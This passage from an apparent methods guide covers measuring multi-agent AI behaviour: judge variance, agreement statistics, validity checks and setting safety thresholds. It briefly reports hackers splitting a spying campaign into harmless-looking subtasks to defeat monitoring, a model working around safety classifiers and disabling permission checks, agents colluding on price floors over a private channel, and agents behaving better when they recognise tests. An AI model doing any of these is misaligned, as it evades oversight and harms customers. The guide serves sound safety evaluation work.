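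*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) estimated such variances for five models that each answered 80 sets of questions and judged all the answers. For GPT-5.2's answers, the variance was 0.634 between question sets, 0.076 between repeated answers and 0.339 between judges, with 0.564 left over. With one answer per set and one judge, averaging over the 80 sets divides every variance except the judge's by 80. The judge then accounts for about 96% of the variance in the average score, so doubling the number of question sets would barely reduce that variance.

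Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating judges, as in the last row of the table. With five judgments per question set, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about which model was best in 51% of repeated samples, compared with 20% for rotating judges. The variances could be quite different for group runs, since interaction can amplify small differences. An observer should therefore estimate them in a small pilot study.

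### Choosing an agreement statistic

The number of judges and the kind of score determine which statistic fits. The recommendations in *Measurement Without Validity* come down to these:

| Judges | Unordered categories | Ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 | Continuous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two score every item | Cohen's kappa | Weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha | Intraclass correlation for absolute agreement |
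| Three or more, same number for every item | Fleiss' kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Some scores missing, or the number varies | Krippendorff's alpha | Krippendorff's alpha | Krippendorff's alpha |

Cohen's kappa is the appropriate measure of agreement when two models each label every message by type, as in El Kandoussi's study of social roles. Repeated scores from one judge measure only that judge's consistency, so none of the statistics for several judges is suitable for them.

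Both kappas compare the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Cohen's version calculates $p_e$ from how often each judge uses each category, and Fleiss' version pools all the judges. Krippendorff's alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can treat a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5.

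On a scale with many steps, exact agreement between raters can be much lower than agreement within one step. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, had a language model rate 1,473 texts on a seven-step scale of opinion. The model gave the same rating as a human annotator for 61.8% of the texts and came within one step for 92.5%. The weighted kappa was 0.777. The annotator was one of the researchers, so another person might have agreed less with the model.

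### Why raw agreement misleads for rare behaviours

Suppose two judges look for collusion in 1,000 messages.

| | Judge B: collusion | Judge B: no collusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: collusion | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Judge A: no collusion | 25 | 945 | 970 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The two judges agree on 950 of the 1,000 messages, or 95%. But two judges that each flagged 3% of messages at random would agree on $0.03^2 + 0.97^2$, or 94.2%. Kappa is therefore $(0.95 - 0.942)/(1 - 0.942)$, or about 0.14. Nearly all the agreement is on messages that neither judge flagged, and each judge did not flag 25 of the 30 messages that the other flagged. If each judge had flagged half of the messages, the same 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90.

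Kappa also falls as a behaviour becomes rarer, even if the judges are no less accurate. Suppose two judges each catch 90% of real cases and wrongly flag 2% of other messages, with independent errors. If half of the messages are real cases, the judges agree on 89% of messages and kappa is 0.78. If only 1% are real cases, they agree on 96% but kappa is 0.27. This low value reflects a real problem, because about 69% of each judge's flags are false. An operator could have people check every flagged message, along with a random sample of the others to find missed cases.

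### Judges that make the same mistake

Agreement statistics such as kappa correct for random coincidence but not for shared errors. If two judges from one model family both mistake politeness for deference, they will agree about polite messages, and this will raise kappa. Such judges are likely to share errors because their training is similar.

Using judges from different model families does not remove this problem. All nine judges in Kohli's mixed panel were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Judges may also overrate related models. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family.

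Kishore built a shared error into the simulated ratings to show how easily such an error can go unnoticed. The model judges gave longer answers higher scores than human raters did. Averaging four prompts and three models gave a generalizability coefficient of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, and Kishore could not detect the bias from either figure. It showed up only in a check of whether the gap between model and human scores grew with length. A researcher using model judges to measure deference could similarly check whether the gap grows with politeness.

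Such checks need human labels, but the results can depend on who provides them. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Each panel's average ratings were reliable, so careless rating does not explain the difference. A report of "agreement with humans" should therefore state who the humans were.

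### Reporting practice and proposed thresholds

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, August 2026) surveyed 55 papers on testing AI agents and found that 26 (47%) reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Caban and three language models coded the papers separately and agreed well about which statistic each paper used ($\alpha = 0.834$). They agreed much less about whether the statistic suited the study ($\alpha = 0.536$), so Caban's broader estimate that 80% of the papers used a wrong, incomplete or missing statistic is less certain.

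The 47% is not an estimate for the whole field, because Caban chose papers to cover different kinds of problem. A missing statistic is also not always a fault, since some of the benchmarks score agents with a fixed rule, such as whether a program passes its tests, and have no second judge to compare.

Caban proposes minimum values of alpha that rise with the consequences of an error:

- 0.67 for exploratory work;
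- 0.70 for scoring safety, bias, fairness or risk;
- 0.80 for scores that decide deployment, compliance or regulatory reporting.

The lowest value comes from Krippendorff's guidance and the other two are Caban's proposals. Stricter standards for more serious decisions are sensible, but the exact numbers deserve less weight. With 200 items in two equally common categories, an agreement of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.10 either way, which is too large to distinguish 0.67 from 0.70. Fixed minimums are also much harder to reach for rare behaviours, which include many of the most dangerous ones.

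Caban also offers a model in which the validity of a test is at most the product of the validity of its tasks, its simulated users and its scoring. With values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the limit would be 0.42. Caban calls this a heuristic, not a theorem. The product is not a real upper limit. If we treat the three values as shares of test items without a fault, up to 70% of items could be sound when the faults fall on the same items, and as few as 25% when they never overlap. The model is still a useful reminder that problems accumulate.

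### When low repeatability is a finding

Low repeatability can also mean that the group changed. Suppose 10% of messages are deferential in the first half of a run and 50% in the second. An analyst who compares the halves might call the metric unreliable, although both figures could be exact. Splitting the same messages at random into two halves would give about 30% in each. If random halves agree and the earlier and later halves do not, the group's behaviour probably changed during the run. An outside observer can make this comparison from the record alone.

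An experimenter can also retest the same agents from a saved state. In one scenario of the personality-test experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the trait scores of agents that had talked changed by a total of 1.68 points. The scores of agents that had done nothing between the tests also changed, by 0.76 points, because the model's answers were partly random. The metric adds up the size of each change regardless of direction, so random changes accumulate instead of cancelling out. When the researchers repeated the tests with this randomness switched off, the scores of the idle agents did not change, while those of the others changed by 1.23 points. The agents that had talked had therefore changed, but by less than first measured.

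Groups with the same set-up can also end up in different states because early events influence what happens later. Fadel and colleagues ran discussions among 25 agents on political questions, three times for each of 36 combinations of model, topic and network. All three discussions ended in the same kind of final state, such as consensus or a lasting split, in only 8 of the 36 combinations. The intraclass correlation of the final spread of opinion was 0.18. A high value would be desirable here because it would mean that repeated runs resemble each other, whereas a high value among messages in one run means that each message adds little information.

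Scoring errors probably explain some of these differences, and the starting opinions also varied between the three discussions. But in 98 of 108 discussions, the agents ended with less varied opinions than the same agents did when they worked alone. These results can be used to predict that discussion will reduce disagreement, but not which final state a particular group will reach.

The intraclass correlation can be low even when an agent's success rate is predictable. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, the tasks do not differ in difficulty and the correlation is zero. Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that a low value does not necessarily mean a bad benchmark, but they advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the correlation also rises. Following this advice would mean rejecting a replacement agent that raised success from 60% on average to 90% on every task.

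When runs really differ, their average can be misleading, as a mean rating can be when reviewers are split, so the observer should also report how often each outcome occurred. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which ran a simulated forum 30 times, treats this variation as something to describe rather than just average out. To check that the variation is real, the observer can have the judges score the same records again. If the new scores match the old ones and the runs still differ, random scoring error is not the cause.

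## Checking that a metric measures what it claims

A validity test is worth running only if the metric could fail it. The Moltbook timing method could not fail Li's shutdown test, because opposite results both counted as support. A developer can avoid this by writing down before the test which results would count against the metric.

Suppose a company has a language model read each discussion among its agents and rate it for conformity from 1 to 5. Five tests could show that the ratings do not measure conformity. They are listed roughly in order of the effort they take.

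| Test | What the company does | Result that counts against the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Asks experts to list the ways agents conform | The judge cannot detect an important one, such as silently dropping an objection |
| Agreement with another method | Compares the ratings with the answers agents gave alone and in company | The two measures barely correlate |
| Separation from rival constructs | Measures other things that could produce the same ratings | The ratings follow a rival construct at least as closely |
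| Deliberate change | Raises the pressure to conform, then changes something irrelevant, such as message length | The ratings ignore the pressure or follow the length |
| New groups | Predicts outcomes in groups that played no part in developing the metric | The predictions do no better than a simple rule |

Many researchers check a metric only by comparing it with another method. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviews 50 tasks in which researchers used language models for measurement. The researchers made this comparison in 38 tasks and reported no validation in 8. In 28 of the remaining 42 tasks, they tested only one aspect of validity.

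Experts can review metrics using a fixed procedure. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-replication. Three members of the team separately rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, covered all of it and would generalise to real use, and they settled disagreements by majority vote. No study got the top rating for generalising. The team adds that a responsible researcher may be unable to run a realistic test of the most dangerous properties. The studies concerned single AI systems, but the procedure would also suit group metrics.

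### Conformity or shared competence?

Agents may reach the same answer because they gave in to one another or because each already knew it. A judge that reads only the discussion could mistake shared competence for conformity. To check for this, the company can measure both conformity and competence in two ways. First, the judge rates each discussion for both. Second, the company calculates two shares from the answer records: the share of planted wrong answers that agents adopt in a group, which measures conformity, and the share of questions they answer correctly alone, which measures competence.

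Four scores give six correlations. These invented figures describe 40 groups.

| Scores compared | Pattern that supports the metric | Pattern that sinks it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity: judge and answer records | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Competence: judge and answer records | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Judge: conformity and competence | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Answer records: conformity and competence | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Judge's conformity and recorded competence | 0.10 | 0.55 |
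| Judge's competence and recorded conformity | 0.05 | 0.15 |

In the pattern that supports the metric, the two measures of conformity correlate with each other (0.65) much more strongly than either does with a measure of competence. In the pattern that counts against it, the judge's conformity rating correlates more strongly with recorded competence (0.55) than with recorded conformity (0.25). The judge's ratings of the two constructs also correlate strongly with each other (0.80), perhaps because it gives high ratings for both whenever agents agree smoothly. If the company finds this second pattern, it should stop calling the rating a measure of conformity, even if the rating is repeatable.

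The psychologists Campbell and Fiske developed this kind of table, which they called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) summarises their rules, under which two measures of the same construct should correlate more strongly than measures of different constructs, even when the latter share a method.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies the stricter rules to language models that play users with assigned personalities. Different measures of the same trait had a significant positive correlation in 99% of 360 tests, so checking for agreement alone would have approved nearly all of them, but only 68% met all the criteria. Ratings of respectfulness could be distinguished from ratings of other traits much more reliably than ratings of intellectual curiosity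 could, so a judge that is valid for one construct may not be valid for another.

Low correlations can also come from unreliable scores. Two measures with reliabilities of $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ and independent errors have an expected correlation of at most $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$. If both measures of conformity had a reliability of 0.5, their correlation would be about 0.5 even if they measured the same thing. Small samples add uncertainty. With 40 groups, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.65 is about 0.42 to 0.80, and the interval around 0.30 is about −0.01 to 0.56, so even the supporting pattern would need more groups to be convincing.

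The two methods must also be likely to make different mistakes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares what models report about themselves with ratings of how they behave. It uses human ratings as its main standard because language-model judges might share biases. Using two such judges with different prompts would be close to using a single method.

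### The PIMMUR audit

An experimenter can check a metric by raising the pressure it should respond to, as Mazumder and colleagues do with their perturbation ladders, or by removing a rival explanation and seeing whether the reported effect remains. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026, revised in September 2026) takes the second approach with simulations that use groups of language models to represent human societies. The researchers checked 576 such studies, found in 350 papers, against six principles.

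| Principle | Requirement | Studies meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or personality | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to statistics the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents retain and update information over time | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | The prompt does not steer agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot work out what the experiment tests | 37.7% |
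| Realism | The researcher compares the results with data on real people, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

At least 91.1% of the studies broke one or more principles, and 2.4% met all six. Missing information left the rest undecided. However, it is easy to break at least one of six principles. If studies met each principle 90% of the time, independently, 47% would still break at least one. The rates for individual principles are more informative. Most studies had agents that interacted, but far fewer ruled out steering or recognition.

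The rate for Minimal-Control is uncertain. Six recent models judged whether each prompt steered the agents, and they flagged 50.6% of prompts on average. But the share that each model accepted ranged from 28.0% to 73.1%, and the models' average agreement with human verdicts was only moderate (a kappa of 0.49 on 33 simulations).

To test Unawareness, the researchers gave the same six models each study's instructions and asked what the experiment was about. The models recognised the experiment in 65.2% of cases. In an earlier pilot with older models and 39 papers, the rate was 50.8%. More capable models may be better at recognising experiments, but the two sets of papers also differed.

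The 65.2% measures what a model can infer when asked, so it does not show that agents thought about the experiment while taking part, or that doing so changed their behaviour. Many of the original studies also used older models than the ones tested. In one of the researchers' own reproductions, agents named the theory under test in their reasoning before deciding how to act, which is more direct evidence.

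### Five experiments repeated

In one reproduction of a study on the spread of fake news, researchers gave a false story to two of 30 agents, and the agents then talked for 20 rounds. The original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias by favouring information that fitted their existing beliefs. Removing this instruction lowered the share of agents that believed the story at the end from 56.1% to 32.8%. Nothing else changed, so this is good evidence that the instruction produced much of the reported effect.

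The paper's claim that the effect "largely collapsed" is too strong, because the story still spread from two agents to about ten. The size of the difference is also less certain than the published 95% interval of 11.5 to 35.1 percentage points suggests. That interval appears to come from a paired test, but the methods section describes an unpaired test, which would give an interval of roughly 6 to 41 points.

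Another reproduction tested social balance theory, which holds that relationships among three people settle into certain patterns, such as three friends or two friends with a common enemy. Agents in the original version received a list of who liked whom, while those in the new version had distinct personalities and had to work out the relationships from conversation. The share of balanced outcomes fell from 60.7% to 34.4%, across 640 runs of each version. The researchers attribute most of this fall to agents no longer recognising the theory.

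That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. Agents without the list also lacked information they needed to balance their relationships, and the scoring changed from positive or negative labels to a sentiment tool that rated agents' written descriptions of one another.

The share of balanced outcomes is also a poor measure of whether agents seek balance. Three agents have six opinions of one another. If each opinion were independently favourable 84% of the time, all six would be favourable in $0.84^6$, or about 35%, of runs. Friendliness alone could therefore produce the 34.4%. The researchers found that agents in the new version were friendlier and often stayed friends with two agents that were enemies of each other.

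The other three reproductions had mixed results:

- In a game of telephone, the original prompt told agents to pass on a message as accurately as possible. Without that instruction, the message lost its meaning faster.
- In a study of herd behaviour, agents changed their answers less often when they had to infer their peers' views from a discussion instead of reading a list of answers. The conformity test of Soffer and colleagues also uses such a list, so it may overstate conformity in conversation.
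- In a study of network growth, a few agents still collected far more friends than the rest when agents chose friends through conversation instead of by popularity. This result survived, although the original had broken three principles.

The researchers chose these five studies partly because each had released its code and violated Minimal-Control or Unawareness. The results therefore show that such violations can create or distort an effect, but not how many of the 576 studies would fail in the same way.

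### When the AI group is the subject

The audit examines claims about human societies, and *The PIMMUR Principles* excludes studies of how AI groups themselves behave. Several of the principles still matter in those studies, but for different reasons.

Minimal-Control matters whenever someone claims that agents do something without being told to. If a company's working prompt tells agents to defer to a manager, a test should keep that instruction, but the result then describes agents given that prompt, not a general tendency to defer. Unawareness matters because agents that recognise a safety test may behave better in it than in normal use. An experimenter can ask fresh copies of the agents what a scenario seems to test, rewrite it so that it is harder to recognise as a test, and check whether the scores change.

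Interaction remains necessary for any claim about what happens between agents. Profile and Memory now mean that the test should match the group in use. If the company runs identical copies with no memory, giving every agent a different personality would make the test less accurate. Realism would require comparison with records of working AI groups instead of data about people.

### Adding scores together

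Some metrics combine several scores into one. The psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui designed the Collective Pathology Index (CPI) to capture the breakdown of a group under pressure. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, applied it to groups of five agents in a simulated facility that pressed them to disclose sexual matters, choose punishments and expel a member. The formula is

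$$\mathrm{CPI} = z(\text{monologue}) + z(\text{sexual}) - z(\text{protective}).$$

Monologue is the share of actions in which an agent writes privately instead of addressing the others. The other two terms count sexual and protective keywords. Each $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which a run differs from its dataset's average. An outside observer could not calculate the index because the monologues are private.

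Suppose agents in one run spend 20% of their actions on monologue, in a dataset where the average is 12% and the standard deviation is 8 percentage points. The monologue term is then 1. If sexual keywords are average and protective keywords are one standard deviation below average, the CPI is $1 + 0 - (-1) = 2$. In a dataset with the same averages but a standard deviation of 16 points for monologue, the same behaviour would give a CPI of 1.5.

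The formula therefore gives equal weight to one standard deviation of each ingredient, although the size of a standard deviation depends on which runs are in the dataset. Standardising a dataset as a whole makes its average CPI zero, so comparing the averages of datasets standardised this way cannot show that one collection of groups is healthier than another.

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) used several methods of standardisation across four earlier studies. For two of them, the paper describes calculating $z$ separately within each combination of condition and language. That calculation would make the average $z$ zero in every condition and remove the differences between conditions that the paper reports, so the description must be wrong or incomplete.

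The signs are also assumptions. The CPI treats protective language as healthy, but Fukui's Dissociation Index (DI) adds it and subtracts sexual language, on the theory that agents may speak protectively while withdrawing from the group. As a result,

$$\mathrm{CPI} + \mathrm{DI} = 2z(\text{monologue}).$$

If monologue is one standard deviation above average, at least one of the two indices must be 1 or higher, whatever else the agents do. A theory that treats a high value on either index as a sign of trouble therefore could not fail in such a run.

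Fukui supports the CPI with a clinical argument that withdrawal, broken boundaries and a lack of protective speech mark the breakdown of a therapy group. Fukui also compared the software's results with human annotations of 200 utterances, which gave a kappa above 0.85 for each ingredient. This agreement is good evidence that the software can find the three ingredients, at least in the kind of text the annotators read, but not that their sum measures collective pathology. In the later study, Fukui acknowledges that nobody has systematically checked the keyword measures against the constructs, and calls this the work's most significant construct-validity limitation.

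The CPI also showed no consistent response when Fukui (2026), in a companion paper with the same title, *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, gave agents increasingly demanding ethical instructions. The difference was −0.14 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.58 to 0.29. Fukui concluded that behaviour had a second dimension and built the DI from the pattern in the same data. The DI rose strongly with the instructions in those data, so this was not an independent test of the index. In the later study, similar instructions to a different model had no significant effect on the DI ($p = 0.379$), but hiding the group's coordinator raised it, as Fukui had predicted.

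There is also no evidence yet that the indices predict performance. In a separate code-review task, groups found at least one planted error in all 125 trials, regardless of condition. Fukui interprets this as a sign that tests of output miss internal problems, but the result is equally consistent with the indices measuring nothing that affects the work. A task hard enough that some groups fail could help distinguish these explanations.

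Anyone who uses such an index should report its components separately, standardise them against one fixed reference dataset, and repeat the analysis with other weights. Fukui tried one alternative, dropping sexual keywords from the DI. This raised the effect of hiding the coordinator from 0.98 to 1.31 standard deviations, so the finding did not depend on those keywords.

### Predicting new groups

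Predicting the behaviour of groups not used to build the model is a harder test. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated over 10,000 communities of language-model agents, mostly with 32 members each. The agents spent eight rounds discussing a mathematical or political question with two possible answers. The researchers decided which agents could exchange messages and labelled each connection friendly or unfriendly.

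They adapted a model that physicists use to describe how magnetic atoms align with their neighbours. Let $s_j$ be +1 if agent $j$ currently holds one answer and −1 if it holds the other. The probability that agent $i$ chooses +1 next is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-h_i}}, \qquad h_i = a\sum_{\text{friendly } j} s_j + b\sum_{\text{unfriendly } j} s_j + g_i.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the weights of friendly and unfriendly contacts, and $g_i$ is the agent's own leaning. For GPT-4o-mini on mathematical questions, $a$ was 3.03 and $b$ was 0.18. An agent with no leaning and three friendly contacts, two at +1 and one at −1, would choose +1 with about 95% probability.

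Agents rarely change their answers, so a rule that always predicts no change would look accurate. The researchers therefore averaged accuracy over four cases: switching to +1, switching to −1, staying at +1 and staying at −1. The no-change rule scores 50% on this measure. On new questions, the model scored 75 to 86% when predicting one round ahead.

El and colleagues also fitted the model to random networks and tested it on three other types of network. With GPT-4o-mini, its predictions one round ahead were 85 to 98% accurate, compared with 51 to 73% for a model in which agents follow the average opinion of the whole community. Predictions of all eight rounds from the opening opinions alone were less accurate, at 60 to 89%. This is strong evidence that the model captures something general about how opinions spread in these communities.

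The model predicts the behaviour of groups better than that of individual agents. On average, its predicted shares of group outcomes, such as a persistent majority or a lasting split, were within about 3 percentage points of the observed shares for mathematical questions and 5 for political ones. But it overestimated how often individual agents switched back and forth. Repeated runs of the same community also often ended differently, so the model predicts the mix of outcomes better than the outcome of any one group.

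Good predictions still do not settle what the fitted numbers mean. El and colleagues divide the weights into a general pull from any contact, $\beta_0$, an extra pull from friendly contacts, $\beta^+$, and a push from unfriendly ones, $\beta^-$:

$$a = \beta_0 + \beta^+, \qquad b = \beta_0 - \beta^-.$$

For GPT-4o-mini, El and colleagues report values of 0.93, 2.10 and 0.75. Values of 2.00, 1.03 and 1.82 would give the same $a$ and $b$, and therefore the same predictions, but the push would then be stronger than the extra pull. They acknowledge that the data cannot determine the three numbers separately, and they choose one solution by fitting $\beta_0$ first. Their broader conclusion that friendly contacts have more influence still holds, because it depends only on $a$ and $b$.

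Contacts with the correct answer seemed to influence agents more than contacts with the wrong one, which El and colleagues describe as truth-seeking. But agents might also move towards the correct answer by reconsidering the question, and the predictions cannot rule this out. Suppose an agent has $d$ contacts, all friendly, and a private lean of strength $c$ towards the correct answer that $g_i$ does not capture. This lean would change $h_i$ exactly as much as adding $c/d$ to the weight of every correct contact and subtracting $c/d$ from the weight of every incorrect one. Letting isolated copies of the agents reconsider for eight rounds would help to separate private reasoning from influence. Message content could matter too, since correct answers may come with better arguments, but the model ignores it.

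A wrong rule can also predict well when the test groups do not vary in the way that would expose it. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured how likely an agent was to share a post after some of its contacts had shared it. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared, the probability was at most 1%. When 20 of 100 had, it was between 20 and 94%, depending on the post. A rule based only on the fraction of contacts who had shared would predict the same probability in both cases.

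They tested such a rule, averaged over agents with different numbers of contacts. In networks where a few agents had very many contacts, its predictions of the share of agents that eventually spread the post were off by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points. In a network where every agent had the same number of contacts, the error was zero.

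## Using a group metric in a safety decision

To use a group metric in a safety decision, an operator needs a specific action to take or reject, a threshold at which the choice changes, the metric's error rates at that threshold, and a result that arrives while the action can still do some good. Without these, even a metric that predicts how new groups will behave can be no help in deciding what to do about them. The action could be to suspend a group of sellers until a person has reviewed its prices, for example, but "watch the sellers for collusion" would be too vague.

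Developers often leave the threshold vague. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's newest models, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a test of whether Mythos 5.2 could help experts develop novel biological weapons. Graders estimated that reproducing the experts' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher number would have crossed it.

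A numerical threshold can't settle a safety decision if the people making it don't trust the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of how well models run online influence campaigns. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but they would be more convincing if Anthropic had stated before the test which results it would act on.

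Timing limits what a group metric can do. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* describes the Fermat experiment with 1,000 agents, in which a classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions offline. A check before each action can prevent damage, but it may miss a pattern spread across many agents. Anderson describes hackers who had Claude split a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks for other Claude agents, which defeated Anthropic's monitoring. A group metric might detect such a pattern, but only after enough actions have been recorded. In Anthropic's pricing game, agents with a private channel had agreed on price floors by round 3. A metric that needs 50 rounds of prices would come too late to protect customers, though it could help to compensate them.

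### Kane's chain from log to action

Peh and colleagues summarise the measurement theorist Michael Kane's account of validation as an argument with four inferences. Scoring goes from an observed performance to a score, generalisation from that score to performance on similar tasks, and extrapolation from there to performance in the real setting. The last inference goes from expected performance to a decision.

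Suppose a company wants to enlarge a swarm of coding agents from 10 to 80. It worries that agents will lock one another out or kill one another's processes, which happened in 2 of 100 test runs with 10 agents.

| Inference | What the company has to believe | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Agents interfered with one another in 2% of the test runs | The log misses some lockouts or counts routine clean-up as interference |
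| Generalisation | Other runs with 10 agents on similar tasks would have about the same rate | All 100 runs used one task and one prompt |
| Extrapolation | 80 agents doing real work would also have about the same rate | Interference becomes more common as the group grows |
| Decision | The rate is low enough to justify the enlargement | One lockout could stop a service that customers depend on |

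Even with perfect scoring, 2 cases in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 7%. But extrapolation is the weakest inference here, because the test runs don't show how interference depends on group size. The same 2% leads to very different forecasts under three simple assumptions:

| Assumption | 10 agents | 20 agents | 40 agents | 80 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group size makes no difference | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
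| Every agent adds the same independent risk | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Every pair of agents adds the same independent risk | 2% | 8% | 30% | 76% |

The last row rises so quickly because 10 agents form 45 pairs and 80 agents form 3,160. Fifty runs with 40 agents would help the company choose between the rows, which more runs with 10 agents would not. In those fifty runs, it should expect about 1 run with interference under the first assumption, 4 under the second and 15 under the third.

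Published results suggest that group size matters. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, agents merged a smaller share of proposed changes as swarms grew from 10 to 80 agents, with a steep drop for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In the Fermat experiment, before each agent had its own virtual machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents on one shared machine had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. A test with 10 agents could easily have missed both problems.

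The decision also depends on the alternatives. Eight separate swarms of 10 would have a 15% chance of interference in at least one of them, the same as one swarm of 80 under the second assumption. But in separate swarms, each incident would affect only one project.

Kane stresses that strong evidence for one inference cannot make up for weak evidence for another. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that this assumes the inferences form a chain. Evidence about AI often comes from separate studies that someone combines later. One study might show that interference among coding agents can be detected from a log, and another that sandbox results predict how customer-service agents behave in real use. Both could be right without supporting any conclusion about coding agents in real use.

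Whether a weak inference matters depends on how the score is used. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) audited the capability scale behind a proposed price index for AI services. The scale failed on scoring because six of the nine reference tests that could be checked gave different results for equally capable models depending on their release year. Leaving out the suspect tests preserved the ranking of the models but changed the distances between them. A company could still use such a score to choose the better of two set-ups, but not to judge a set-up against a fixed threshold, because a change in distances can move a set-up across the threshold.

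*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Kane's approach to machine-learning benchmarks, notes that broader conclusions require more evidence. Developers of ratings often have evidence only for the narrower conclusions. For example, *AgentStripes* (2026), which proposes maturity levels for AI agents, states that it supports only parts of the scoring and generalisation inferences. Most group metrics have similarly limited support.

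### What an alarm means when collusion is rare

Suppose 1% of groups collude. A metric detects 90% of them and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. Among 10,000 groups, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not colluding | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15%, are true. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of groups that collude (the base rate), $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

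$$P(\text{collusion} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The alarm is still informative, since it raises the probability of collusion from 1% to 15%. But an operator who accused every group that triggered it would be wrong 85% of the time.

Some dangerous behaviours are much rarer. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or starting other agents with their permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses by the model). At a base rate of 0.01%, about one in 550 alarms from the metric above would be true. The metric's false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009% for half of its alarms to be true.

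The base rate and error rates also have to refer to the same unit as the decision. If a run contains 1,000 completions and each independently has a 0.01% chance of the behaviour, about 10% of runs will contain at least one case. A monitor that raises a false alarm on 5% of completions would raise one in practically every run, so an operator deciding about whole runs needs error rates per run.

Estimates of error rates are uncertain. If a metric detected 18 of 20 groups known to collude, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would be 68 to 99%. If it raised a false alarm for 5 of 100 honest groups, the interval for its false alarm rate would be 1.6 to 11.3%. If 1% of monitored groups collude and the detection rate is 90%, this range of false alarm rates means that between 7 and 36% of alarms would be correct.

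### Deriving the threshold from the costs

Whether a 15% chance of collusion justifies an action depends on what each mistake would cost. Let $C_M$ be the cost of leaving a colluding group alone and $C_F$ the cost of suspending an honest one. If the probability of collusion is $p$, suspension has the lower expected cost when $p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F$, or

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If a missed case costs \$50,000 and a wrongful suspension costs \$2,000, the operator should suspend any group with more than a 3.8% chance of collusion, so a 15% chance is enough to justify suspension. If the two mistakes cost the same, the operator should suspend only groups with more than a 50% chance.

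Most metrics give a score, and the operator has to choose the cut-off above which a score triggers an alarm. A lower cut-off flags more colluding groups but also more honest ones. In this invented example, 100 of 10,000 groups collude and a wrongful suspension costs \$2,000. The last three columns give the total cost of missing colluding groups and suspending honest ones.

| Cut-off | Detected | False alarms | If a miss costs \$10,000 | If a miss costs \$50,000 | If a miss costs \$1 million |
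|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.5% | \$0.5 million | \$2.1 million | \$40.1 million |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | \$1.1 million | \$1.5 million | \$11.0 million |
| Low | 98% | 20% | \$4.0 million | \$4.1 million | \$6.0 million |

The best cut-off is lower when misses do more harm. Anthropic used similar reasoning with Fable 5.1. Because the model was better at cyberattacks than its predecessors, the company gave its safety classifiers a wider margin and accepted that they would block some harmless requests.

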